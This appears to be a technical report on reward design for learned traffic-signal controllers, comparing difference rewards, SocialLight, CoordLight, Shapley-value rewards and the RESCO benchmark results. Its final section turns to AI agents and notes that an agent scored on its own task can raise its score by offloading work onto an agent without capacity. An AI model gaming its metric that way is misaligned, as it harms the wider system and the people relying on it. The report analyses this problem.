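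Managers need to learn only a few broad decisions, and workers get quick feedback from their own intersections. But a manager rewarded for moving traffic through its own region may send too much of it into the next, which repeats the original problem between regions. Ma and Wu's managers therefore coordinate with one another. The 2022 version trains them together with QMIX and redraws the regions as traffic changes.

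### How far the effects of an action reach

Guannan Qu, Adam Wierman and Na Li (2020) worked out when an agent can safely ignore distant parts of a network. They assume that each intersection's next state depends only on its own action, its current state and the current states of its immediate neighbours. A change three roads away then takes at least three steps to reach an intersection, and by then discounting has reduced its importance.

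Let Qᵢ be the expected return from intersection i's own reward. Take two situations that are identical within κ roads of i but may differ in any way further out. The difference between their values is at most

c · ρ^(κ+1)

If each reward lies between 0 and r_max, the bound holds with c = r_max/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ. A signal can therefore estimate how its actions affect the network from the returns of intersections within κ roads, and the error shrinks exponentially as κ grows.

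This method gives full weight to every intersection within the chosen radius, unlike the reward in the Monaco experiment. When B is inside the radius, A's extension counts as 5 − 8 = −3, which is its effect on the network.

The general bound is too loose to justify a small radius. With γ = 0.99 and a radius of two roads, the possible error is still 97% of the largest return an intersection could receive. A small radius is accurate only if influence fades faster than discounting alone requires. Qu, Wierman and Li later proved such a decay for long-run average rewards, where discounting does not help, if neighbouring agents affect one another weakly enough.

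Light traffic may satisfy this condition. Suppose a lane at B can serve 0.25 cars a second on average and 0.15 arrive. Six extra cars from A then lengthen the queue for about a minute. If 0.24 arrive each second, the spare capacity is only 0.01 cars a second, and the same six cars lengthen the queue for ten minutes. During that time, the longer queue can change B's decisions, which can in turn affect traffic further away.

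When roads fill up, a signal's influence may not fade with distance. In a row of ten full roads that can each discharge 0.5 cars a second, an extra 20 seconds of red at the far end makes the last road lose ten departures. The gap in the flow then moves back along the row until the first road also loses ten departures. If the gap takes 40 seconds to pass along each road, it arrives after 80 decisions, and discounting at γ = 0.99 still leaves the loss with 45% of its original weight.

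Even the basic assumption about neighbours can fail on very short roads. If a full road holds only two cars and each driver starts one second after the one in front, a newly opened space can pass through two such roads within one five-second step. A radius that works in the middle of the day may therefore be too small at rush hour, when widening it would also add the most noise.

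## Rewards for marginal contribution in SocialLight and CoordLight

A neighbourhood reward penalises signal A for the delay it causes at signal B, but A's reward then also changes with everything else that happens at B. A difference reward removes much of this noise by crediting each signal only with the change its own action makes to the network's score. SocialLight (2023) and CoordLight (2026) use learned estimates of that change within a small neighbourhood.

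### The difference reward and its proof

Let z stand for the actions of all signals and G(z) for the network's score. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, define a reward that, in its simplest form, is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with signal i's action replaced by a default)

To see why this reward is aligned, keep the other signals' actions fixed and compare two actions x and y for signal i. The second term is the same in both cases, because the default has replaced i's action, so

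Dᵢ(x) − Dᵢ(y) = G(x) − G(y)

Any change of action therefore changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as it changes G.

In the example with signals A and B, if the default is not to extend A's green, the extension scores 5 − 8 = −3 vehicle-minutes and A's controller learns to avoid it. If the default is to extend, the extension scores 0 and not extending scores +3, so not extending is still better by 3 vehicle-minutes. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that the reward is aligned whatever the default. It also describes a version that subtracts the average over the agent's possible actions.

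The subtraction also removes noise that a shared score would include. If an accident elsewhere adds 200 vehicle-minutes of delay just as A extends its green, that delay appears in both terms and cancels out.

### The cost of knowing what would have happened

No detector can measure the second term, because it describes traffic that never occurred. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) write in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that a designer instead needs the complete reward function, a simulator that can return to an earlier state, or a learned model of the reward. Simulation quickly comes to require a lot of computation. With 196 signals and eight phases each, trying every alternative phase for one signal at a time takes 196 × 7 = 1,372 extra runs per decision.

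Recent work tries to avoid these runs. *Look Back* (2026) trains a model that uses what the other agents actually contributed, so it doesn't also have to predict their behaviour. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) picks the default action from the agent's own experience and estimates the difference with a learned value function.

Castellini and colleagues compute a difference reward at every step and add up the results, which can leave delayed harm out of the total. If A extends its green, the first step gives +5. Drivers at B later lose 8 vehicle-minutes, but by then the extra cars are already there, so the loss occurs whether A takes its actual next action or the default. The loss therefore cancels, and the extension scores +5 in total, as it would under a purely local reward. The paper's convergence proof does not account for this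 because it assumes the later subtracted terms are independent of A's current action. To include the harm, a designer has to compare everything that follows the extension with everything that would have followed the default action.

Wolpert and Tumer found a way to do this without simulating a second future. They list everything an action could affect, such as the queue at B over the next few minutes, and set all of it to a fixed value in the second term. The resulting history may be physically impossible, but it no longer depends on the action, so the proof still holds. But a longer list removes less noise. If the list covers the whole network, the second term is a constant, and the reward differs from the shared score only by that constant.

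An incomplete list breaks exact alignment, but it can still work well. Wolpert and Tumer tested this on data networks with a crude list covering traffic bound for the same destination in the same period. The routing cost per packet was up to 32% higher when each router instead chose the lowest-cost path for its own packets, even though those routers had exact data on recent loads.

COMA, which had fairly short queues in the two-signal experiment, uses a learned value function. It scores an action by

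Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) · Q(s, a with i's action replaced by b)

where πᵢ(b) is the probability that signal i chooses b. Since Q estimates the whole future return, it includes the later harm at B. But Q depends on every signal's action, and Castellini and colleagues point out that it is hard to learn for more than a few agents.

### SocialLight's local version

*SocialLight* (Goel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem to one signal and its direct neighbours. Each controller observes queues, waiting times, pressure and the current phase at these intersections, then chooses one of eight phases to run for a fixed time.

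Each signal's reward is the unweighted sum of its own and its neighbours' rewards, which are based on queue length. The extension at A therefore scores 5 − 8 = −3 before any counterfactual calculation.

The critic takes as input the whole neighbourhood's observations and the neighbours' actions, and estimates the neighbourhood's return for each action the signal itself could take. With four neighbours and eight phases per signal, a separate output for every joint action would require 8⁵ = 32,768 outputs, but this critic needs only eight.

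Finally, the method averages these eight estimates, weighted by the controller's current probabilities, to obtain a baseline. Suppose there are only two actions, both equally likely, and the critic predicts −103 if A extends and −100 if it does not. The baseline is −101.5, so extending scores −1.5 and not extending scores +1.5. The gap is still 3, but a busy neighbourhood no longer gives every action a large negative score.

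When Goel and colleagues used this difference directly, as COMA does, the policies failed to improve. They suspect that the critic's estimates were too inaccurate early in training. Their solution replaces the estimate for the chosen action with the reward that actually followed:

advantage = r(t) + γ·b(t+1) − b(t)

Here r is the neighbourhood reward and b is the baseline. The method then adds the advantages of later steps with decreasing weights. If discounting alone reduced these weights, the later baselines would cancel, as in potential-based shaping. The score would then be the observed return minus b(t), which would still include the delayed harm at B. The method reduces the weights further, which makes the score less noisy but somewhat less accurate.

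Goel and colleagues tested SocialLight in SUMO on a five-by-five grid adapted from the MA2C experiments. They built it and two simpler versions on A3C, an actor-critic method that collects experience in several simulations at once.

| Controller | Queue (vehicles) | Delay at intersections (s) | Trip time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 5.00 | 61 | 885 |
| IA2C | 3.27 | 58 | 705 |
| MA2C | 2.24 | 22 | 598 |
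| Q-learning, linear | 3.76 | 93 | 463 |
| A3C, own reward | 1.71 | 38 | 395 |
| A3C, neighbourhood reward | 1.11 | 25 | 386 |
| SocialLight | 0.74 | 10 | 310 |

In the last three rows, replacing the signal's own reward with the neighbourhood reward shortened queues by 35% but trips by only 2%. Adding the counterfactual baseline, with a critic that also receives the neighbours' actions, shortened queues by another 33% and trips by 20%. The baseline doesn't change which actions the neighbourhood reward favours, so nearly all of the gain in trip time came from better learning rather than a better objective. The averages have large spreads (244 seconds for SocialLight's trip time), which probably reflect differences between trips more than differences between training runs.

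### What CoordLight changes

In *CoordLight*, Zhang and colleagues describe each incoming lane with six numbers:

- the vehicles standing in the queue
- the vehicles entering the lane
- the vehicles leaving it
- the vehicles still moving
- the distance from the end of the queue to the first moving vehicle
- the number of vehicles close behind that one

Ten cars that will reach the queue within five seconds matter more to the next decision than ten cars at the far end of the road, but a simple vehicle count doesn't distinguish between them. The neural networks are also trained to predict the next queue lengths, which makes them more likely to use information about how close cars are to the queue.

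CoordLight's policy update builds on PPO, which limits how much each round of training can change a policy. A memory component stores recent observations, and attention combines the neighbours' data, as in CoLight. CoordLight's critic also receives the neighbours' actions, but it estimates one value for the situation rather than one for each of the signal's own actions. With perfect learning, this value would equal SocialLight's weighted average for the same reward, but CoordLight learns this baseline directly.

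CoordLight also uses a narrower reward, the negative of the queue lengths on the signal's incoming and outgoing lanes. This reward counts cars waiting on the road from A to B, but not those on B's cross street. If more than 3 of the 8 vehicle-minutes lost at B are on the cross street, the extension raises A's reward even though the network loses time overall. SocialLight's reward would count all 8. Zhang and colleagues also trained CoordLight with SocialLight's reward and report that the method can learn from either reward.

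They compared the controllers in CityFlow on grids based on Jinan (12 signals), Hangzhou (16) and New York (196), with up to 15,862 vehicles in an hour. The table gives average travel times in seconds, and the numbered columns are different traffic patterns. A car still on the road at the end is counted as arriving at that moment. DenseLight is a learned controller from 2023 whose reward measures how far vehicles fall short of the distance they could ideally have covered. Its results come from its own paper.

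| Controller | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 | New York 1 | New York 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 346 | 290 | 317 | 432 | 359 | 1,507 | 1,660 |
| Max pressure | 274 | 245 | 246 | 289 | 349 | 1,180 | 1,536 |
| CoLight | 276 | 237 | 278 | 271 | 297 | 1,222 | 1,476 |
| MPLight | 301 | 259 | 261 | 343 | 282 | 1,168 | 1,597 |
| DenseLight | 227 | 216 | 240 | 248 | 272 | 803 | – |
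| SocialLight | 218 | 212 | 210 | 255 | 289 | 772 | 1,107 |
| CoordLight | 199 | 198 | 191 | 248 | 251 | 748 | 1,039 |

SocialLight's largest advantage over the older methods was in New York. Goel and colleagues had found the same in their own tests, where it beat the best alternative in New York by 22% and 25%. In those tests, however, it took 301 seconds on the second Hangzhou pattern, and three other learned controllers did better.

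CoordLight's travel times were 2.5% to 13% shorter than SocialLight's. Zhang and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant on all seven patterns. Their test compares ten simulations per pattern after training, so it shows that these particular trained controllers differ. It gives little evidence of how much the results would vary if the researchers trained each method again.

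The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of CoordLight at a time, all used the second Hangzhou pattern:

- Replacing the six lane features with vehicle counts made queues longer and more uneven.
- Without the attention and memory components, training quickly settled on a much worse policy.
- Without the neighbours' actions in the critic, learning was slower and less stable.

All of these versions kept the same reward, so the tests measure the effects of information and learning but not of the incentive. In a separate New York experiment, the new lane features also improved SocialLight and plain independent PPO. Part of CoordLight's lead over SocialLight therefore comes from a better description of traffic, which would help a controller with almost any reward. The features also tolerate imprecise cameras, since errors with a standard deviation of 30 metres in the first moving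 vehicle's position raised travel time by little more than 2%.

### Harm beyond the neighbourhood

Suppose that extending the green at signal A cuts delay by 5 vehicle-minutes at A but adds 2 at B and 6 at C, the next signal after B. Total delay across the network rises by 3, but SocialLight's reward for A is 5 − 2 = +3 because it leaves out C. A better critic would only predict this +3 more accurately.

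Zhao and Li prove a general version of this point for single decisions. The learning signal is unbiased only if it includes every reward the action affects, and including other agents' rewards adds only noise. The ideal neighbourhood therefore consists of the agents whose rewards an action affects, and it may extend further along a main road than along a side street.

Agents can still make the right choice when some of the harm is left out. In Zhao and Li's ring game, counting only the harm to the nearest neighbours, half of the total, was enough to make the agents give up the harmful action.

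Goel and colleagues argue that overlapping neighbourhoods spread cooperation through the whole network. This can happen if B holds cars back to protect C, whose queue is included in B's reward. A's reward then includes the resulting delay at B. But if B lets the cars through, A's controller never receives the penalty for the queue at C.

The general bound on distant influence, which *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) restates, is also loose here. At CoordLight's discount factor of 0.98 and a radius of one road, it allows an error of up to 96% of the largest possible return.

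### Shapley-value rewards

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's result among its members. It imagines the team assembling in every possible order and gives each member the average change that occurs when that member joins. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple intersections traffic signal control based on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, apply it to each signal and its neighbours. For a team of n signals, signal i receives

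φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where C runs over all groups of the other members and v(C) is the value of a group. They hoped to avoid choosing a weight for the neighbours' rewards, because results can depend heavily on that weight.

The outcome depends on v, which Liu and colleagues define as the average of the members' local rewards. If A and B are the whole team and an empty group is worth 0, A's reward is

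½·r_A + ½·[ (r_A + r_B)/2 − r_B ] = ¾·r_A − ¼·r_B

The neighbour's reward has a negative weight, so extending the green would score ¾·5 + ¼·8 = 5.75, more than the 5 it scores under a purely local reward. With four neighbours, the weights are about 0.46 for the signal's own reward and −0.06 for each neighbour's. The formula therefore again gives fixed weights, and those on the neighbours' rewards have the wrong sign for cooperation.

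The two signals' shares add up to the team's average reward, as Shapley values should, but that does not align them with the network's goal. They are misaligned because v(B) uses the delay that B's drivers suffered after A's extension, while a proper counterfactual would use the delay they would have had without it. If v measured the network's score with only the group's members departing from their defaults, A's share for the extension would be −3. Even then, the Shapley value would average over cases in which the other signals use their defaults, so it would not always rank A's actions in the same order as the network's score.

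The method nevertheless worked well in simulation. On a two-by-two grid, independent Q-learning had an average travel time of 168 seconds. Sharing observations between neighbours reduced it to 157, and adding the Shapley reward reduced it to 146. Giving less weight to outdated experience during training brought it to 144. With varying traffic, the average travel time was 179 seconds with the Shapley reward, compared with 193 with a shared average reward.

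One possible explanation is that subtracting the neighbours' rewards removes fluctuations that affect the whole area, much as a baseline does, while a small symmetric grid gives controllers few chances to gain by making their neighbours worse off. The software may also differ from the published formula. On larger maps, the full method took 1,054 seconds in New York, compared with 1,459 for CoLight, but CoLight was slightly faster in Hangzhou. Liu and colleagues list the computation needed for Shapley values as a limitation, although with their choice of v the fixed weights would make the calculation trivial.

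### Dividing the reward by traffic waves

In *Network-wide Optimum Signal Control by Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning utilizing Traffic Wave Propagation*, Hashimoto, Fukuda and colleagues (2025) argue that signals can reach the network optimum without any shared reward. Their objective is throughput, the number of cars that complete their trips. Each signal's reward is the negative of the growth in queues on its own approaches. When demand is fixed, the sum of these rewards measures network-wide throughput.

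The argument depends on how quickly one signal can affect another. Cars released by a signal form a forward wave that takes time to reach the next one. When a road is full, the effects of a signal at its far end travel backwards more slowly. In their test, the waves move at 36 and 10 kilometres an hour, so they take 20 and 72 seconds to cover 200 metres. During a five-second step, the change in a signal's queues therefore depends only on the current traffic and that signal's own action:

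r(s, a) = Σⱼ rⱼ(s, aⱼ)

The proof assumes that every wave takes longer than one step to reach the next signal. It also assumes that demand and routes are fixed, that the state contains everything needed to predict traffic, and that each signal has learned the exact value of its actions. It then works backwards from the final step, where each signal can maximise its own reward separately. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that the same is true at every earlier step.

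This argument already fails at the step before last, because A's action at that step helps determine how many cars are waiting at B in the final step. B's future reward therefore depends on A's action as well as its own. So although the delay separates the signals' rewards within one step, it does not separate their returns over time.

For example, suppose B will be overloaded for the rest of the simulation. A can either send six cars towards B or let five side-street cars leave the network. Sending the six shortens A's queues by six and later lengthens B's by six, so no additional car finishes its trip, while letting the side-street cars leave completes five trips. A's own reward is higher for sending the six, even though every wave takes longer than a step.

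Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a one-way main road with five signals and more traffic than the signals could serve. The best plan gives the main road 65 seconds of green and the side streets 75, with 10 seconds lost in each cycle. The learned green times averaged 64 and 74 seconds. When each signal received data only from its own intersection, the averages were 69 and 75.

The signals' individual rewards barely conflict in this test, although the paper presents the result as clear evidence of a network optimum. Under the best plan, the first signal lets through 780 of the 900 main-road cars that arrive each hour. The other four can then serve all their traffic, so the plan is also best for each of them. Only the first signal could gain by favouring the main road. Swapping its two green times would slow the growth of its own queues from 120 to 96 cars an hour. At the discount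 factor of 0.95, rewards count mainly over the next 100 seconds or so, and in that time the gain is less than one car.

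## Independent and coordinated signals compared on real city maps

Signals that learn only from their own traffic have often done as well as signals designed to cooperate, and sometimes better. The best-known examples come from simulations of two German cities, Cologne and Ingolstadt, with real road layouts and calibrated traffic. These results suggest that local rewards don't always harm a network, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the methods also differ in what they observe and how they learn.

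### The RESCO benchmark

Researchers used to test new controllers mostly on their own scenarios, which made the results hard to compare. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) introduced RESCO, a set of SUMO simulations with common software for all methods. For both Cologne and Ingolstadt, it includes a single intersection, a corridor (three and seven signals, respectively) and a region (eight and 21 signals).

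Detectors cover 200 metres around each intersection. Every ten seconds each signal chooses a phase, and a change of phase costs three seconds of yellow. The learned methods differ as follows:

| Method | What a signal observes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Queues, approaching cars, speeds and waiting times on its own approaches | Minus waiting time at its own intersection |
| Independent PPO | The same | The same |
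| MPLight | Its phase and the pressure of each movement | Minus pressure |
| FMA2C | Its own and its neighbours' traffic, and the neighbours' recent policies | Its own and its neighbours' discounted rewards, with goals set by regional managers |

The next table gives average trip times in seconds on the maps with several signals. Each figure comes from a method's best training episode, averaged over five runs.

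| Method | Cologne corridor | Cologne region | Ingolstadt corridor | Ingolstadt region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 59 | 86 | 69 | 197 |
| Independent PPO | 57 | 86 | 68 | 205 |
| MPLight | 102 | 124 | 77 | 216 |
| FMA2C | 62 | 98 | 85 | 227 |

Independent Q-learning beat MPLight and FMA2C on all four maps. It also beat them at the two single intersections, where trips were 5% to 14% shorter. A lone signal has no neighbours to cooperate with, so part of the lead must come from better observations or easier learning.

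Choosing the best episode hides how unstable some methods were. In the Ingolstadt region, MPLight's average delay was 78 seconds in episode 64 but more than 200 by the end of training. Independent PPO also failed to stabilize on several maps. Over the last ten episodes, independent Q-learning did best everywhere except in the Cologne region, where PPO still performed well.

Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight performed poorly because all its signals share one neural network, which suits a regular grid better than a city with irregular intersections. If they are right, the problem is in the learning method rather than the pressure reward.

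FMA2C did much better on a synthetic grid, beating independent Q-learning by 44%. The grid has two-lane main roads and one-lane avenues and is modelled on the one in FMA2C's original paper. Ault and Sharon caution against using these results to rank the learned methods. They used the grid only to check their software, and the sensing assumptions could differ between methods.

### Changing the reward and little else

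*LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Its versions of independent Q-learning and PressLight have the same listed observations, choice of actions and type of learning, but independent Q-learning's reward counts waiting vehicles, while PressLight's uses pressure. CoLight keeps the queue-based reward and adds information from neighbours. The table gives average travel times in seconds in two simulators.

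| Method | Grid, SUMO | Grid, CityFlow | Cologne corridor, SUMO | Cologne corridor, CityFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 143 | 134 | 60 | 70 |
| PressLight | 147 | 142 | 77 | 53 |
| CoLight | 144 | 139 | – | – |
| MPLight | 158 | 141 | 96 | 53 |
| Max pressure | 144 | 143 | 60 | 57 |

On the four-by-four grid, neither pressure nor information from neighbours improved on the local reward. On the Cologne corridor, whether they helped depended on the simulator. The CityFlow result for independent Q-learning looks doubtful, because the paper lists 3,509 completed trips for it and about 2,790 for nearly every other successful method with the same traffic. The simulator still matters if that result is excluded, since MPLight was far behind max pressure in SUMO but slightly ahead of it in CityFlow.

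Ault and Sharon compared a wider range of learning methods in *Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control*, running nine general-purpose algorithms on the RESCO maps. In the Ingolstadt region, only independent learners settled on a policy. QMIX and COMA failed on every map, probably because their default settings did not suit traffic. In the Cologne region, however, VDN performed nearly as well as RESCO's independent Q-learning.

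The general-purpose algorithms in this study normally give all agents one shared reward, even when each agent learns separately, so "independent" does not always mean "locally rewarded." RESCO's version of independent Q-learning used local rewards and did significantly better than the three general-purpose independent methods. Ault and Sharon attribute this mainly to its local rewards and to how it combines data from lanes on the same road, but they did not test these two changes separately.

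### Short roads in Cologne

The Cologne corridor has only three signals, but it was the hardest map for coordination. Ault and Sharon cite the short distances between its intersections as a reason. In the Ingolstadt region, by contrast, signals can be far apart, which weakens their influence on one another. None of the algorithms in Ault and Sharon's later study beat a fixed plan on the Cologne corridor.

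*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* repeated the comparison in 2025 with four of the RESCO methods. On the corridor, travel time was 88 seconds with FMA2C, the fastest of the learned methods, and 76 seconds with the fixed plan. A fixed plan can coordinate closely spaced signals without any controller predicting the others' actions.

Independent Q-learning can find a fast policy on this corridor, as its best episodes in RESCO show, but it has trouble keeping it. In the 2025 study, its travel time at the end of training was about two and a half times its best, while FMA2C's was only 20% above its best. When the researchers ran a trained version of independent Q-learning in 100 more simulations, travel time averaged 130 seconds with a standard deviation of 158, which suggests that most runs went well and a few went very badly. This could be because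 the other signals' policies change, or because a local reward lets one signal overload the next, or both.

### What happens during incidents

The 2025 study also added two incidents per simulated hour, which blocked lanes at random places. Some drivers learned of an incident and changed their route, while others slowed down or changed lanes near it. The table gives average travel times in seconds without and with incidents. For the learned methods, these are averages over the best stretch of training.

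| Controller | Grid | Cologne corridor | Cologne region | Ingolstadt region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 205 / 214 | 76 / 117 | 115 / 129 | 295 / 309 |
| Greedy rule | 145 / 161 | 135 / 158 | 85 / 93 | 302 / 334 |
| Max pressure | 160 / 182 | 129 / 190 | 92 / 108 | 551 / 551 |
| Independent Q-learning | 146 / 192 | 92 / 150 | 86 / 102 | 243 / 263 |
| Independent PPO | 224 / 271 | 115 / 190 | 111 / 178 | 310 / 337 |
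| MPLight | 160 / 187 | 111 / 179 | 99 / 107 | 285 / 307 |
| FMA2C | 216 / 234 | 88 / 127 | 98 / 109 | 253 / 282 |

On the grid, every learned method fell behind the greedy rule once incidents occurred. The greedy rule ignores both the road ahead and the neighbouring signals, so attending only to local traffic cannot by itself explain why the learned methods did badly.

The study describes FMA2C as the most robust method. Its travel times often rose less during incidents, partly because they were longer to begin with. Independent Q-learning still had shorter travel times than FMA2C during incidents on three of these four maps.

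Training with incidents did not reliably help. In Ingolstadt region tests that included incidents, independent Q-learning averaged 285 seconds when trained without incidents and 453 when trained with them. FMA2C averaged 366 seconds when trained without incidents and 334 when trained with them. The study suggests that the controllers adapted too closely to the specific incidents used in training.

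Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) report a newer comparison from the same research group in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*. They include CoSLight, another method for coordinating learned signals, and their own planner. Their travel times also count the delay of drivers waiting to enter the network. The table gives averages for the Ingolstadt region over 25 runs with incidents and 4,240 scheduled cars.

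| Controller | Travel time (s) | Trips completed | Cars that never entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 308 | 3,802 | 20 |
| Max pressure | 310 | 3,753 | 193 |
| FMA2C | 313 | 3,856 | 29 |
| Independent PPO | 323 | 3,799 | 25 |
| Fixed timing | 333 | 3,808 | 27 |
| MPLight | 340 | 3,701 | 162 |
| CoSLight | 477 | 3,432 | 44 |
| Network planner | 233 | 3,958 | 12 |

Independent Q-learning again matched or beat the coordinated learners on travel time, although FMA2C completed slightly more trips. The planner did far better than all of them. It uses a neural network to predict how traffic will respond to different phases. The signals take turns revising their planned phases, and a signal keeps a revision only if it lowers the predicted total of queues and waiting time across the network.

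The planner's success depends on data about where the cars are and good predictions of how they will respond, as well as on its network-wide objective. When Nguyen and colleagues removed its data on queues further back from the intersections, travel time rose by 73 seconds, and the planner was no longer distinguishable from max pressure. In a separate test, they kept the sensors and the objective but replaced the neural network with a conventional traffic model, and travel time rose by 31%.

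On the grid, independent Q-learning was second only to the planner in three of the five scenarios, at 149 to 156 seconds. The ranking was very different in the most severe scenario, which included a full road closure until the end of the run. There, independent Q-learning took 573 seconds, independent PPO took 341, and the three coordinated learners took between 233 and 277.

This pattern fits the idea that cooperation matters most when roads are blocked, but the evidence is limited because the researchers tested only one trained version of each method. This version of independent Q-learning had also trained without incidents, so the closure may have created queues unlike any it had encountered.

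### The case for weak cooperation

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning for Weakly Cooperative Multiagent Traffic Control Problem*, argue that traffic signals do not all need to be trained on the same city-wide reward. Nearby intersections affect one another much more than distant ones, and traffic conditions differ across a city, so rewards from far away mostly add noise to what a signal learns.

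Even purely local rewards may do little harm. Suppose intersection A extends its green and lets six cars through that would otherwise have waited 30 seconds. This saves them 3 vehicle-minutes, while drivers on A's side street lose 0.5, so A's local reward rises by 2.5. If the six cars then wait 30 seconds at the next intersection, B, A has been rewarded for the wrong choice. But the network loses only 0.5 vehicle-minutes, because the six cars wait as long at B as they would have at A.

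The mistake causes much more delay when the six cars hold up other people at B. They might block the entrance to a turning lane, or B might have to hold a busy cross street at red to clear them. Both are less likely with moderate demand, long roads and few conflicting flows. Cars also spread out along a long road, so the exact moment A turns red has less effect at B.

In the RESCO results, independent Q-learning did better than MPLight, even though it observes only the approaches to its own intersection and MPLight observes queues on the roads ahead. Downstream data can help a controller anticipate congestion, but it does not explain independent Q-learning's advantage.

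Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found little difference between learned methods on long roads. In *HALight*, they simulated 16 intersections in Hangzhou with 600-metre roads. In the busier of two scenarios, with all detectors working, six learned methods had average travel times between 304 and 306 seconds, compared with 333 for fixed timing. The six included Q-learning with one shared neural network, a pressure-based method and *HALight*, whose signals exchange messages with their neighbours.

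The differences grew when detectors failed. With 40% of lane readings missing, *HALight* averaged 314 seconds, while the same training method without messages averaged 392. The shared Q-learning method failed to settle on a policy. But another method without messages, which gives each intersection its own policy, took only 317 seconds. Sharing information therefore helped, but it was not the only way to cope with missing data.

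Zhang and colleagues tested their argument by changing only the reward. Their "local" reward is minus the average queue at a signal and its direct neighbours, which this report calls a neighbourhood reward. In the example where A gains 5 vehicle-minutes and B loses 8, if A has four neighbours, it would score (5 − 8)/5 = −0.6 and would not choose the extension. Unlike CityLight's formula, this average gives B's traffic the same weight as A's.

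They trained signals on each reward with both ordinary Q-learning and a "lenient" version. Early in training, the lenient version learns less from disappointing results, because another signal's random action may have caused them. It also gives less weight to old experience, because the other signals behaved differently then. The table shows average travel times in seconds, with ordinary learning first and lenient learning second.

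| Reward | Jinan | Hangzhou | Synthetic grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own and neighbours' queues | 332 / 255 | 266 / 264 | 361 / 250 |
| All queues, discounted by distance | 349 / 275 | 286 / 276 | 442 / 259 |
| All queues equally | 639 / 368 | 315 / 295 | 749 / 291 |

The neighbourhood reward did best in every case. On the synthetic grid, however, lenient learning cut the global reward's disadvantage from 388 seconds to 41 without changing the reward, so most of that disadvantage came from difficulty in learning.

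The experiment supports limiting a reward to nearby traffic, but it does not show that a signal can ignore its neighbours, because every version of the reward included them. Zhao and Li's Manhattan experiment did test a reward that left neighbours out, and queues were only slightly longer than when the reward included nearby signals.

### Whether the roads fill up

A finding of weak cooperation depends as much on traffic conditions as on the signals, so it matters how busy the benchmarks are. The RESCO grid carries about 1,473 cars an hour through 16 intersections. Even if every car passed through seven signals, the most on any direct route, the average intersection would serve about 640 cars an hour on 12 incoming lanes, well below the saturation flow of a single lane. In the CityFlow runs by Mei and colleagues, every learned method completed all 1,473 trips.

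The choice of method mattered much more under heavier traffic. Zhang and colleagues' synthetic grid has as many signals as the Hangzhou map but more than seven times the traffic. Cars on the grid completed 9,107 trips in an hour under independent Q-learning with the neighbourhood reward, and 10,251 under lenient learning. In Hangzhou, with about 2,800 cars an hour, they completed 2,795 under both methods.

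The busier scenario in *HALight* was still far from spillback. With working detectors, all the learned methods averaged fewer than three waiting cars per intersection, while one lane of a 600-metre road can hold about 80. The simulation also had no yellow phase, so signals could switch without losing green time.

Ingolstadt is closer to capacity, at least near the stop lines. Half of the lanes there are no longer than 24 metres, enough for about three cars. Nguyen and colleagues found that 57% to 62% of the queued length was further back, where the learned controllers had no detectors. A reward that covers only these short lanes leaves out many drivers at the signal's own intersection, and a neighbourhood reward built from the same lanes would leave them out too.

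Queues in Ingolstadt also reached the edge of the network and kept some cars from entering, including 193 per run under max pressure. This is evidence that the roads were overfull, but it does not show how often queues inside the network blocked another signal.

RESCO and the 2025 study measure queues, delays, and waiting and travel times. Averaging these over an hour and a whole network can hide a road that is full for two minutes. A better test would raise demand in steps, record how long each road stays full, and compare rewards while keeping the learning method the same. In SUMO, it should also count the stuck cars that the simulator removes, or turn removal off, as Mei and colleagues did.

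### Field evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* describes learned signal control as largely undeployed on real urban networks and concludes that current methods are not ready for reliable use there. The Pittsburgh system and the max-pressure trials do not provide field evidence about learned control, because their controllers follow scheduling or pressure rules instead of learning from a reward.

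One obstacle is that learned signals can cause longer delays when traffic changes. In a test on the grid, the researchers trained controllers in normal traffic, then let them keep learning with incidents. Independent Q-learning's average travel time jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. MPLight's rose by about 60 seconds and FMA2C's by about 25, though FMA2C had started at 217. Drivers would face delays like these if a city let its signals learn on the street.

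A field trial would also have to measure traffic beyond the intersection where the controller was changed. If A's controller saves 5 vehicle-minutes at A but adds 8 at B, a before-and-after study at A alone would show only the improvement. To detect the harm, researchers would need queue data from neighbouring intersections and travel times for whole trips, preferably from periods that alternate between the old and new controllers so that changes in demand do not distort the comparison.

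## Dividing an objective among other AI agents

A company that deploys several AI agents usually gives each one a task and scores it on that task. An agent can raise its score by passing work to another agent that has no capacity for it, much as a signal can send cars towards a full road. Designers can easily adapt the main traffic remedies to this case, but those remedies rely on features of road traffic that groups of language-model agents often lack.

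### A support agent and a billing agent

In an invented example, a support agent receives 120 easy tickets and 80 hard ones in an eight-hour day. It solves an easy ticket in 2 minutes. It can solve a hard one in 6 minutes, or spend 1 minute forwarding it to a billing agent that can solve 56 cases a day.

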